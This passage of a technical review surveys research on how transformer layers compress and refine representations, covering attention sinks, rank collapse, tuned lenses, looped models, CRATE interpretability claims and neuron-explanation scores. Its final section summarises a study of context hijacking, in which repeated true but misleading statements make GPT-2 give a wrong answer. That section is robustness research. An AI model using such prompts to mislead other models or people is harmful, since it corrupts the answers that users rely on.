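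### Entropy within a prompt

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out after each layer. Treat the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, and let pⱼ be the share of their total squared length along the matrix's j-th principal direction. The matrix entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Two perpendicular tokens of equal length have a matrix entropy of 1 bit, and two tokens on the same line have an entropy of zero. Unlike the coding rate, matrix entropy stays the same when all the tokens shrink or grow by the same factor. It does depend on their relative lengths, so if one of the two perpendicular tokens is 100 times as long as the other, the entropy is only about 0.0015 bits.

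In Pythia-410M, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a token, had high entropy across its layers. An image model that predicts the next patch had a dip like Pythia's. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next item causes the dip. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba, a language model without attention, also learns to predict the next token and had a much flatter curve.

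Vectors from intermediate layers scored up to 16 percentage points higher than those from the final layer on tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Lower entropy does not always accompany greater ability. Qwen 2.5-Math, a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher entropy than the original.

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at each stage within a layer. The separate outputs of attention and the MLP showed only mild compression. The sharp drop appeared after the residual connection added these outputs to the existing vectors.

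### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip mostly to a single token, the special marker that many language models process at the start of the text. In an early layer, the marker's vector can grow to a thousand or more times its previous length, an example of a massive activation. Many heads also give most of their attention to the marker, which makes it an attention sink. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, the long vector, the sink and the dip appeared together.

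The dip in entropy follows mathematically from the marker's relative length. Let c be the squared length of the marker's vector divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one direction must account for at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. In a prompt of 100 tokens, if the marker is 100 times as long as each of the others, c is about 101. One direction then accounts for at least 99% of the total, and the entropy cannot exceed about 0.14 bits. It would be 6.6 bits if all the tokens' vectors were perpendicular and equally long. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a slightly tighter version of this limit almost equals the measured entropy, so the arrangement of the other tokens can explain little of the dip.

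An intervention by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports this account. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the marker. The marker's vector then stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long vector develops in several stages, and they had to block every stage to eliminate the dip in entropy.

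So the MLP starts the dip, at least in these models, and the immediate cause is the length of one vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Skean and colleagues probably saw the drop only after the residual connection because every later residual sum includes the long vector, while the separate outputs of attention and the MLP don't have to.

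The sink is less tightly linked to the long vector. In some models the sink remained after the dip disappeared, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the middle layers as keeping high-level context and discarding redundancy. Low entropy is weak evidence for this, because a long marker lowers the entropy even if the other 99 tokens keep all their differences. In most current models, normalisation rescales each token separately before attention and the MLP use it, so the marker's length does not make the other tokens more alike. A better test would be to repeat the measurement without the marker, or with all tokens scaled to the same length.

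The sinks also make it harder to attribute the compression to attention. The marker's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends mainly to the marker adds almost nothing to the other tokens. The entropy is therefore lowest in layers where many heads add very little, whereas in the clustering theory tokens gather because attention keeps averaging them.

The entropy also does not fall steadily with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that tokens mix broadly in roughly the first fifth of the layers, that entropy is low until about 85% of the depth, and that a renewed expansion follows as the other tokens' vectors grow longer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) finds a different curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where the entropy drops sharply after the first layer and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32. In Qwen3-4B, it starts high, falls and rises again.

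The late expansion seems useful. Applying a model's final step to the vectors from an intermediate layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In several models, these predictions improved most sharply in the last phase, while simple classifiers worked best on vectors from the middle layers. A theory in which every layer compresses would have to explain why next-token prediction improves most as the entropy rises.

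### Rank collapse

Attention can compress far too much if nothing counteracts it. Suppose the three tokens from the first worked example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), pass through attention layers with identity matrices for Q, K and V but no residual connection, so each average replaces the old token. After one layer the tokens are (0.84, 0.58), (0.58, 0.84) and (0.79, 0.79). After two, all three are within 0.01 of (0.74, 0.74). The matrix entropy is now almost zero, and the tokens would be hard for a later layer to distinguish.

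Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove a general version of this rank collapse. Let r measure how far the tokens are from being identical. For a single head without residual connections or MLPs, each layer satisfies

r_new ≤ C r³

where C depends on the size of the weights. If C is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the limits after three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens have similar queries, so they take almost the same average of tokens that already differ little. The proof requires C or the initial differences to be small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse in practice well beyond those conditions.

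Residual connections can prevent rank collapse because they give each token a path around every attention layer. Dong and colleagues prove that with these connections, infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse at any depth. MLPs can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation plays no role, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite later work by Xinyi Wu and others in which it can prevent the collapse.

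A collapsed set of tokens would score very well on a measure that rewarded only low entropy. The R term in sparse rate reduction counters this by rewarding tokens that are spread out, but spreading them out preserves differences whether or not they matter for predicting the next token.

### When a good estimate gives a bad prediction

Chedid defines the missing requirement as predictive sufficiency, which a summary of the context meets if the full context would not improve the prediction of the next token. For the coin sequences, the difference between the number of As and the number of Bs is sufficient, even though it leaves out the order of the letters.

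Attention can produce an excellent summary by one standard and still fail this test. Suppose a query is a noisy copy of one of the keys, and we don't know which. Under particular assumptions about the noise and how likely each key was beforehand, the softmax weights are exactly the probabilities that each key was the source. If each value is the average information its source would supply, the attention output estimates the true source's information with the lowest possible expected squared error.

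But an average can merge situations that require different predictions. If two equally likely sources have values −1 and 1, a head's best estimate is 0, the same as when both values are 0. If the next token depends on the square of the value, the correct prediction requires 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Chedid calculates how much such a merger increases the loss. Suppose two equally common contexts share one summary. The next token is A with probability 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. The best prediction from the summary alone gives A a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is 0.368 nats per token higher than if the model knew the context. If the model's final step predicts 0.6 instead, the loss rises by another 0.020 nats. In general, the excess loss is the loss from information missing from the summary plus the loss from errors in using what remains. A better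 final step can reduce only the loss from those errors.

The analysis is purely theoretical, and Chedid notes that trained heads need not satisfy its assumptions. The division of the loss is also hard to apply to a real model. Taken literally, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the final vector identifies the whole prompt, so no information is missing and all the excess loss comes from poor use of that information. A more informative division would have to limit the precision of the vectors or the complexity of the final step, and the size of each part of the loss would then depend on that limit.

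## Do successive layers act as steps of one optimisation?

In several models, next-token predictions improve most sharply in the last layers. This might suggest that a transformer works like an iterative algorithm, with each layer improving the estimate it receives. If so, each layer's update should point towards lower loss. Neighbouring layers should do similar work, so skipping one or swapping two should do little harm. Running extra layers should improve the estimate further.

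The main alternative is that layers build different features in stages. To complete "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is", a model might first identify the city, then the country, then the capital. Even a rough version of "Paris" would not have to exist before the last stage, and swapping the stages would ruin the answer.

### Updates and the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave an argument that applies to any network with residual connections. If layer j adds Fⱼ to its input hⱼ, and the updates are small, then

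L(h_last) ≈ L(h_first) + Σⱼ Fⱼ·∇L(hⱼ)

where L(h) is the loss the network would have if its final classifier read the vector h directly. Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine between update and gradient was negative in every block, and more strongly so in later ones.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude was much larger than chance would produce but never exceeded 0.05. This means that at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient, since that share is the square of the cosine.

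A low cosine is partly expected, because the gradient depends on which token comes next. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the model already gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient then points one way if the first token follows and the opposite way if the second does, so no update can reliably go against it.

The sum in the formula must be negative in any network that predicts better at its last layer than at its first, whether its layers act as steps of one optimisation or as distinct stages. The finding that every layer contributes is more informative, because a layer that only prepared features for later ones could have a cosine of zero.

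### Reading a prediction from each layer

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns the vectors from an earlier layer into predictions by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix. In GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found the method unreliable in other models. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top prediction was often just the current token.

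Their tuned lens first multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds another vector, both trained separately for each layer to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With this correction, perplexity fell from layer to layer in models with up to 20 billion parameters. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies the tuned lens to three architectures, including recurrent ones, so the pattern isn't unique to attention.

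Both readings predict this improvement. In the Lyon example, a lens trained on vectors that encode "France" would predict "Paris" better than one trained on vectors that encode only "Lyon", even though no layer had refined an earlier estimate of the answer.

A single readout that worked at every layer would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the layers keep an estimate in a common format and update it. The logit lens applies one readout to every layer, and its failures in early layers count against the step-by-step interpretation there. Those failures aren't decisive, since the format of an estimate could change gradually with depth. When Belrose and colleagues applied one layer's tuned lens to other layers of Pythia 12B, the loss rose only a little for neighbouring layers and tended to rise more for distant ones. That fits a slowly changing format, but residual connections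 would carry most other features from layer to layer in the same way.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, almost 80% of these early predictions had changed. But a lens trained to match the final prediction will predict common tokens when a vector contains little information. An early "the" may therefore be the lens's best guess, not a guess that the model makes and then refines.

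An intervention by Gupta and colleagues gives clearer evidence, which favours stages. They copied a layer's activity from a run on a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they copied a layer after a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative". The model seems to determine which answers are allowed before selecting one.

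### Skipping and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. However, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues also deleted each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn and found that only the first was crucial.

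These results rule out a long chain in which every layer needs the exact output of the one before. They are consistent with an iterative algorithm, where omitting one step can change the result very little. In the line-fitting example with a step size of 0.1, each gradient step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so twenty steps reduce the error in w from 2 to 0.006, and nineteen reduce it to 0.008.

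However, layers that made independent estimates would pass too. If twenty layers each contributed a noisy estimate of the same correction and the model averaged them, losing one would raise the variance of the error by only about 5%, and the order of the layers would make no difference.

Stages can also be consistent with the test if each spans several layers. Lad and colleagues propose four stages with blurred boundaries. Early layers combine word pieces into words and names, and the next group builds features from the context. Layers from about halfway turn these features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen those predictions.

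### Steps or votes?

Unlike a vote, a gradient step depends on the error that earlier steps have left. In the line-fitting example, the first two steps add 0.5 and 0.375 to w. If we skip the first, the second adds 0.5 instead of 0.375, a third more.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although those layers still mattered for the output. The later layers therefore look more like separate contributions to the output than successive steps. But successive steps would also depend only weakly on one another if they were very small. If each removed 5% of the error,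 skipping one would enlarge the next by only about 5%.

The second half of the network does fit the idea that layers refine a prediction. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction around the middle of the network. When Csordás and colleagues skipped second-half layers only for earlier tokens, the processing of later tokens hardly changed. So these layers seem mainly to refine the prediction at the current token rather than compute results for later tokens to use.

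We might also expect an iterative solver to use more of its layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

They then trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread a similar process over more layers, each making a smaller change. If it had added steps at the end, its tenth layer should have matched the smaller model's tenth.

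Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked whether these small changes follow a smooth path or average out errors. Neighbouring updates should point in similar directions on a smooth path, but the updates were only weakly aligned in the language models they tested. Processing also didn't stop early for easy tokens. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the vectors by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents.

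Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks, without attention, to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network followed a smooth path and training had converged, the part of the loss that depends on depth was roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the depth, so doubling the depth would cut it to about an eighth. When the deeper network's layers were unrelated, doubling the depth only halved it. About 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, close to the exponent of 1 expected from averaging.

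The exponent alone isn't conclusive, because imitating a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. The weak alignment is better evidence against plain gradient descent in small steps. It is weaker evidence against an algorithm that changes its direction or objective at each layer, but such an algorithm is hard to distinguish from a set of different layers.

### Running a trained model's layers again

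If middle layers are steps towards a better answer, repeating them should improve the answer. Lys, Gripon and colleagues tested this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026), using Gemma 2 2B on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They ran a block of layers three times, trying every possible start and end layer, and every choice lowered accuracy.

Averaging the vectors from successive passes through the repeated layers gave small gains instead. Accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.8% to 69.5%, with an uncertainty of 1.3 points, but the layers were chosen using the same test. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Random changes of the same size generally did worse than the averaged passes, so the repeated layers may provide some useful information.

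Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, divided a block's update into smaller steps. With K passes through a block g, each pass computes

x_new = (1 − 1/K)x + (1/K)g(x)

Suppose g is the gradient step that moves w from 0 to 0.5. Applying the step twice at full size would move w to 0.875, closer to the right answer of 2. Applying it twice at half size would move w to 0.47, about where the single step ended. If real layers worked this way, repeating them at full size should help more than repeating them with smaller steps. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, with full-size repetition usually making results worse.

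In Qwen3-1.7B, applying the smaller steps to four middle layers raised average accuracy on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but applying them to six lowered it by 0.82 points, and applying them to all 28 layers lowered it by almost 28 points. Chen and colleagues argue that the original layers approximate a path that smaller steps follow more accurately. In their small demonstration network, however, two smaller steps raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36, because the later layers had learned to use the output of the original step rather than a more accurate one.

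Full repetition could fail even if a layer can still improve the estimate, because the later layers may be unable to use vectors of an unfamiliar size. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that repeating an image classifier's last block made its activations explode. After they scaled down the block's output, 20 extra passes raised accuracy on about 51 borderline test images from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images, and the loss on the test set increased.

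### Models built to repeat a block

Looped, or recurrent-depth, models apply the same block of layers many times, so by design they repeat a fixed procedure. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four of them and measured how far the vectors were from the values they reached after 128 passes. In Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops, the vectors quickly approached a fixed point, where another pass changes almost nothing. In Ouro, the vectors kept drifting.

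The main difference seems to be that the three models that converged feed the original input back into the block on every pass, while Ouro doesn't. Blayney and colleagues found that feeding the input back produced fixed points even in most of the untrained networks they tested, so convergence alone is not evidence of a learned optimisation. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes starting from random noise as another way to push a model towards a fixed point that depends on its input.

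Convergence is useful in practice. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes and controlled how strongly each pass preserved the previous vectors. The most stable version kept a steady perplexity for up to 128 passes. In the version that fully preserved the previous vectors, the vectors kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran more than 16 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes a design that stops when it reaches a fixed point, and *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes models that solve for the fixed point directly. In Huginn, tokens converge after different numbers of passes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.14 between the number of passes and a token's position, but does not compare the number of passes with the token's difficulty.

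In the models that converged, each layer in the repeated block generally had its own fixed point, so the vectors followed the same circuit on every pass. If all the layers were steps towards one minimum, they would share a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues also found that each pass often went through stages like those of an ordinary transformer. In Ouro, early layers on later passes moved the vectors away from the next-token format, and later layers brought them back. A whole pass may therefore act as one step of an iterative procedure while the layers within it do different jobs.

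Even for whole passes, a fixed point doesn't identify an objective. Any converging process can be described as reducing its distance from its end point, but we can calculate that distance only once we know the end point.

### Where the reading fits

Liu and colleagues' test of factual recall suggests how layers can form distinct stages while layers within a stage act similarly. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one vector at a time from a normal run. Two groups of layers helped to recover "Seattle", an earlier one that processed the name and a later one that used the result at the word "downtown". Several layers within each group had similar effects.

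In a standard transformer, the later layers therefore best fit the description of steps in one optimisation, but only in the loose sense that they gradually improve one prediction. The evidence suggests that even these layers make many partly independent corrections rather than carrying out successive steps of one algorithm. The first layer fits the description poorly, and much of the first half of the network seems to build features that later layers need.

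The gradient measurements used the next-token loss as the objective. None of these experiments measured a coding rate, an attention energy or the error of an implicit regression, so the gradual improvement in later layers isn't evidence that those layers optimise any of these quantities.

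## Do these accounts make models easier to explain and predict?

An account that is only roughly true of trained models could still help people explain what those models do. Yu and colleagues make the boldest promise of this kind when they call CRATE "mathematically fully interpretable", but they mean this more narrowly than it sounds. In the longer version of their paper, they define a white-box network as one in which people understand the motivation and structure of each layer, as a step that approximately improves some objective.

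Suppose CRATE labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf. We know from the derivation that each attention head projects image patches onto a subspace and averages the ones that are similar there, but we don't know whether a given subspace represents fur, snow or something without a name, because the model learned it during training. Even if we could label every subspace, we would still have to find out which ones led the model to answer "wolf". A linear regression on a thousand pixels is a white-box model in the same sense, and its coefficients may mean nothing to a person.

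The intended role of CRATE's layers is in some doubt, since the attention half raised the coding rate in Hu and colleagues' tests on random data. Successors are still described as white-box models. For example, *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026), which modifies the Token Statistics Transformer, reports that its new attention layer preserves "white-box interpretability".

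### The hope of proofs about safety

*Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared soon after the longer CRATE paper of November 2023. It raised the larger hope that, if a trained CRATE optimises a known measure of compression, people could reason about its behaviour mathematically. They might even prove that it is safe, or at least prove some premises of a safety argument. The post's author admitted lacking the expertise to assess the paper fully.

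According to the post, the paper proves that training produces networks that optimise sparse rate reduction, but Yu and colleagues support that claim only with measurements. Even a proof would leave most safety questions open, because the objective doesn't determine the output. If we swap two coordinates in every final token and in the subspaces, the coding rates and the number of nonzero entries stay the same, but the classifier may give a different answer.

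One commenter was encouraged by the shared code and competitive accuracy, but on a quick look found little evidence of interpretability beyond some attention maps. The post's author replied that the paper's analyses were mostly of a type common for image networks. Another remark in the discussion was that a good test would need a language model with at least 7 billion parameters, far more than any CRATE had. According to the post, language models also seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, and it is unclear how this fits with nearly perpendicular subspaces.

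### Object outlines in attention maps

Yu, Chu and colleagues later studied the attention maps more closely in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*. They trained CRATE and standard vision transformers (ViTs) to label images, without giving the models the objects' locations. The classifier makes its prediction from one extra token, the class token. For each image, the researchers took this token's attention to the image patches in the second-to-last layer and compared the high-attention region with the object's true outline.

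The score is the area in both regions divided by the area in either. Two regions of equal size score 24% if they share about 39% of their area, and 14% if they share a quarter. DINO, in the last row of the table, is a method for training without labels that was already known to produce such maps.

| Model | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| ViT | Labels | 14.1% | 19.2% |
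| ViT | DINO | 27.0% | 27.3% |

CRATE also did better than the label-trained ViTs at locating objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, although every model did badly. Among the Base models, average precision was 1.3% for CRATE, 0.4% for the ViT and 2.5% for the ViT trained with DINO. Vectors from deeper CRATE layers gave better outlines, which fits the idea that each layer improves the arrangement of the tokens.

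To find the cause, Yu and colleagues swapped parts between the small models. Replacing the ViT's attention with CRATE's raised its outline score from 14.1% to 22.0%. Replacing only the MLP with CRATE's sparsifying step raised the score to 18.4%, and making both changes raised it to 23.9%. So most of the gain comes from CRATE's attention, which differs from the ViT's mainly in using a single matrix for queries, keys and values.

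This is a success for the design, but it can be explained without the compression argument. With a shared matrix, a head's scores measure how similar two tokens are within its subspace, so patches of the same object tend to attend to one another. The DINO result also shows that an ordinary transformer can produce better outlines if it is trained differently.

Yu and colleagues then picked four heads by looking at their attention maps for an image of, for example, a horse. In images of other animals, the same heads highlighted the legs, the body, the face and the ears. The researchers could not tell from the derivation which head would highlight which part, so they found out by inspection, as they would have with an ordinary model.

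An attention map shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites 2019 work by Serrano and Smith which found that attention patterns were not a reliable guide to causal importance. A more direct test would be to disable the "leg" head and check whether the model still recognises horses.

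### Scoring explanations of neurons

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, compared CRATE with GPT-2-style models on text. A neuron here is one entry in the wide middle layer of GPT-2's MLP, or in the code that CRATE's sparsifying half computes. They scored each neuron in three steps:

1. One language model, Mistral 7B, reads excerpts marked with the neuron's activity and writes a short explanation, such as "dates with a month and a day".
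2. A second model, LLaMA-2 7B, sees only the explanation and some text, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guessed and the real activity, times 100.

They used three versions of the test, two of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's top-and-random version checks the guesses on the five excerpts that activate the neuron most and on five random ones, while its random-only version uses just the random ones. Anthropic's version uses excerpts of eight tokens instead of 64 and covers the neuron's whole range of activity. The table gives average scores, with CRATE's first in each pair.

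| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-and-random | Random-only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE does better in every comparison except those between one-layer models. Bai and Ma emphasise its 103% relative improvement on the random-only test at six layers. At 12 layers, the improvement is only 7% on the top-and-random test and 3% on the short excerpts.

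All the scores are also low. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half a percent of the variation in a neuron's activity, so the typical explanation is nearly useless for either model. Some neurons do much better, such as one in the three-layer CRATE whose explanation involved the regulation of mRNA, which scored 44.

CRATE's lead depends partly on which model does the guessing. Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random test with GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, and compared LLaMA-2 7B with LLaMA-2 70B as the guesser. For the two-layer models, CRATE led by 7.8 to 4.4 with the smaller guesser but only by 7.3 to 7.1 with the larger one. For three layers, it led by 9.0 to 4.4 with the smaller guesser and 8.1 to 6.5 with the larger one. At six layers, the lead remained. Bai and Ma say the choice of guesser doesn't affect their conclusions, which seems too confident for the smallest models.

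CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. The three-layer CRATE had a loss of 3.46, against 3.11 for GPT-2, so it gave the correct next token about 30% less probability on average. Bai and Ma checked whether worse models have neurons that are easier to explain. They found the opposite within CRATE, whose neurons were easier to explain after 158 billion training tokens than after 79 billion. Size doesn't account for CRATE's advantage in explainability either, because the 12-layer CRATE beat the six-layer GPT-2 on all three tests with almost the same number of parameters.

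### Derivation or sparsity?

Greater sparsity can't explain CRATE's lead, because in Bai and Ma's own measurements its neurons were active more often than GPT-2's. Sparsity would have been the obvious explanation, since a neuron that is active on few tokens should be easier to describe. Bai and Ma reply that the two measurements concern different things. GPT-2's neurons only contribute to an update, which the residual connection adds to a dense vector, whereas CRATE's code is the whole representation at that point. This is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't make sparsity the reason for the higher scores, which come from the neurons they measured.

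CRATE might score higher on these tests partly because its neurons are less sparse. If a neuron is rarely active, five random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict, so its score will be low or erratic. Bai and Ma acknowledge this weakness of random-only scoring, and say that the short-excerpt test favours sparse neurons. In the larger models, CRATE's relative lead is biggest on the random-only test and smallest on the short excerpts, as we would expect if part of the lead came from its neurons being active more often.

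The link to the objective is also weak over the course of training. Early on, CRATE's activations became sparser from layer to layer, as intended. This trend faded as training continued, even though the explanations kept improving. Bai and Ma suggest that the trend may have faded because the model overfitted to next-token prediction.

Swapping parts one at a time, as in the study of object outlines, would help to identify the cause. Researchers could use a GPT-2 with shared matrices but no sparsifying step to test the effect of the attention half. They could also use a CRATE that subtracts its attention output, as Hu and colleagues' variant does, to test whether the direction of the compression step matters.

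Bai and Ma compared CRATE with the usual way of making neurons sparser, which is to train a separate network afterwards, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of features, with few active at once. On short excerpts, across the six layers of the three smallest models, autoencoders raised the average score from about 11 to 17 for CRATE and from about 10 to 17 for GPT-2. Bai and Ma take GPT-2's slightly larger gain as a sign that CRATE's representation was already better. But the two models end up with almost the same score, so most of the benefit is available without changing the architecture. On the tests with longer excerpts, however, GPT-2 with autoencoders still scored below CRATE without them.

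CRATE has a practical advantage over autoencoders for changing a model's behaviour, because a person can raise a neuron's activity directly. Steering through an autoencoder introduces errors, because it reconstructs the original activity imperfectly. Training an autoencoder also takes about a day for one layer of the larger models on a single graphics processor.

### Limiting what attention can send

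Researchers can also add compression to the training loss and then inspect the trained model. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) does this with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers of three heads each. A bottleneck after every head turns its output into a noisy code, and the patch receives only what a decoder can recover from that code. The training loss includes a penalty equal to β times an upper bound on the information in all the codes. A head incurs no penalty if it sends every patch the same message.

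Patches exchange information only through attention, so β controls the total exchange. On 100 ImageNet classes, the model scored 69.2% without attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention. Exchanging about one nat for every ten patches raised the score one or two percentage points above 69.2%, and exchanging one nat per patch raised it about two more.

With β at 10, only one of the 36 heads stayed active. Its message to a patch seemed to indicate whether similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying each of 1,024 patches to 4, 16 or 64 other places. The message shifted further as the number of copies increased. A head that had seemed to do something else, taken from a model with β at 4, showed no such pattern. All three training runs with β at 10 produced a head that responded to repetition.

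This evidence is stronger than a set of attention maps because the copying test changed the input and checked the explanation's predictions about the result. The bottleneck also lets an explanation of one head cover more of the model. If that head is practically the only channel between patches, and it passes a single number, then explaining the number accounts for nearly all the information that passes between them. In an unrestricted model, explaining one head leaves 35 others to explain.

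The models that are easiest to explain are less accurate, because they exchange so little information that they perform much like the model without attention. With β at 0.01, all 36 heads were active, and Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between the sparse cases and models that approach normal performance. Each value of β also needs its own training run, so the method can't explain an already deployed model. The penalty leaves fewer messages to interpret, but Murphy still had to form a hypothesis about what they meant and test it.

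### Predicting resistance to misleading examples

The optimisation accounts have produced at least one prediction about behaviour that people care about. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that mislead a model with true statements. GPT-2 correctly completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but if the prompt first repeats "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" enough times, it answers "basketball". This took 2 repetitions for the 12-layer GPT-2, 8 for the 24-layer and 11 for the 36-layer. Deeper models also took more repetitions to mislead on average across four types of question, each with several hundred examples.

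Their theory treats an L-layer linear transformer as L steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The starting weights represent what the model remembers from training. The misleading examples are copies of the query moved onto the boundary between two classes and given the opposite label. Li and colleagues prove that the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in each training prompt. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error on misleading prompts is then at most

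c₁ − c₂(1 − Nd/(nL))^L

where N is the number of misleading examples and d is the dimension of the inputs. The bound rises with N and falls as n or L grows.

For example, suppose the starting weights are (0, 1) and the query is (1, 0.5). The query's score is 0.5, which puts it in the positive class. Each misleading example is (1, 0) with the label −1. With one layer and a step size of 0.01, each example lowers the first weight by 0.01, so the 51st changes the answer to negative. If the training prompts had been twice as long, the step size would be half as large, and it would take 101 examples to change the answer.

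Depth matters less in this example. Dividing the same total step among 12 layers delays the flip from the 51st example to the 68th, because each layer corrects for what the previous ones have done. Using 24 layers delays it only to the 69th, a much smaller change than the jump from 2 to 8 repetitions between the 12-layer and 24-layer GPT-2. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't strictly rule out a bigger effect, but the simplest reading greatly underestimates the effect's size, though it predicts the right direction. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider and generally better at prediction, which could explain their resistance even if their layers don't perform gradient steps.

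Li and colleagues ran more controlled tests on synthetic classification problems. They trained linear transformers of different depths on prompts of different lengths. Accuracy fell towards 50% as they added misleading examples, but it fell more slowly in deeper models and in models trained on longer prompts. Fixed-width models with the GPT-2 architecture also did better when they were deeper.

These results support the predicted trends but not the proof itself, which needs n to be much larger than d². With 20-dimensional inputs, d² is 400, but the training prompts for the linear transformers had at most 40 examples. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible version of gradient descent, with equal steps in every direction. This assumption is doubtful for larger softmax models, because attacks built for a one-step version failed to control them in Anwar and colleagues' tests.

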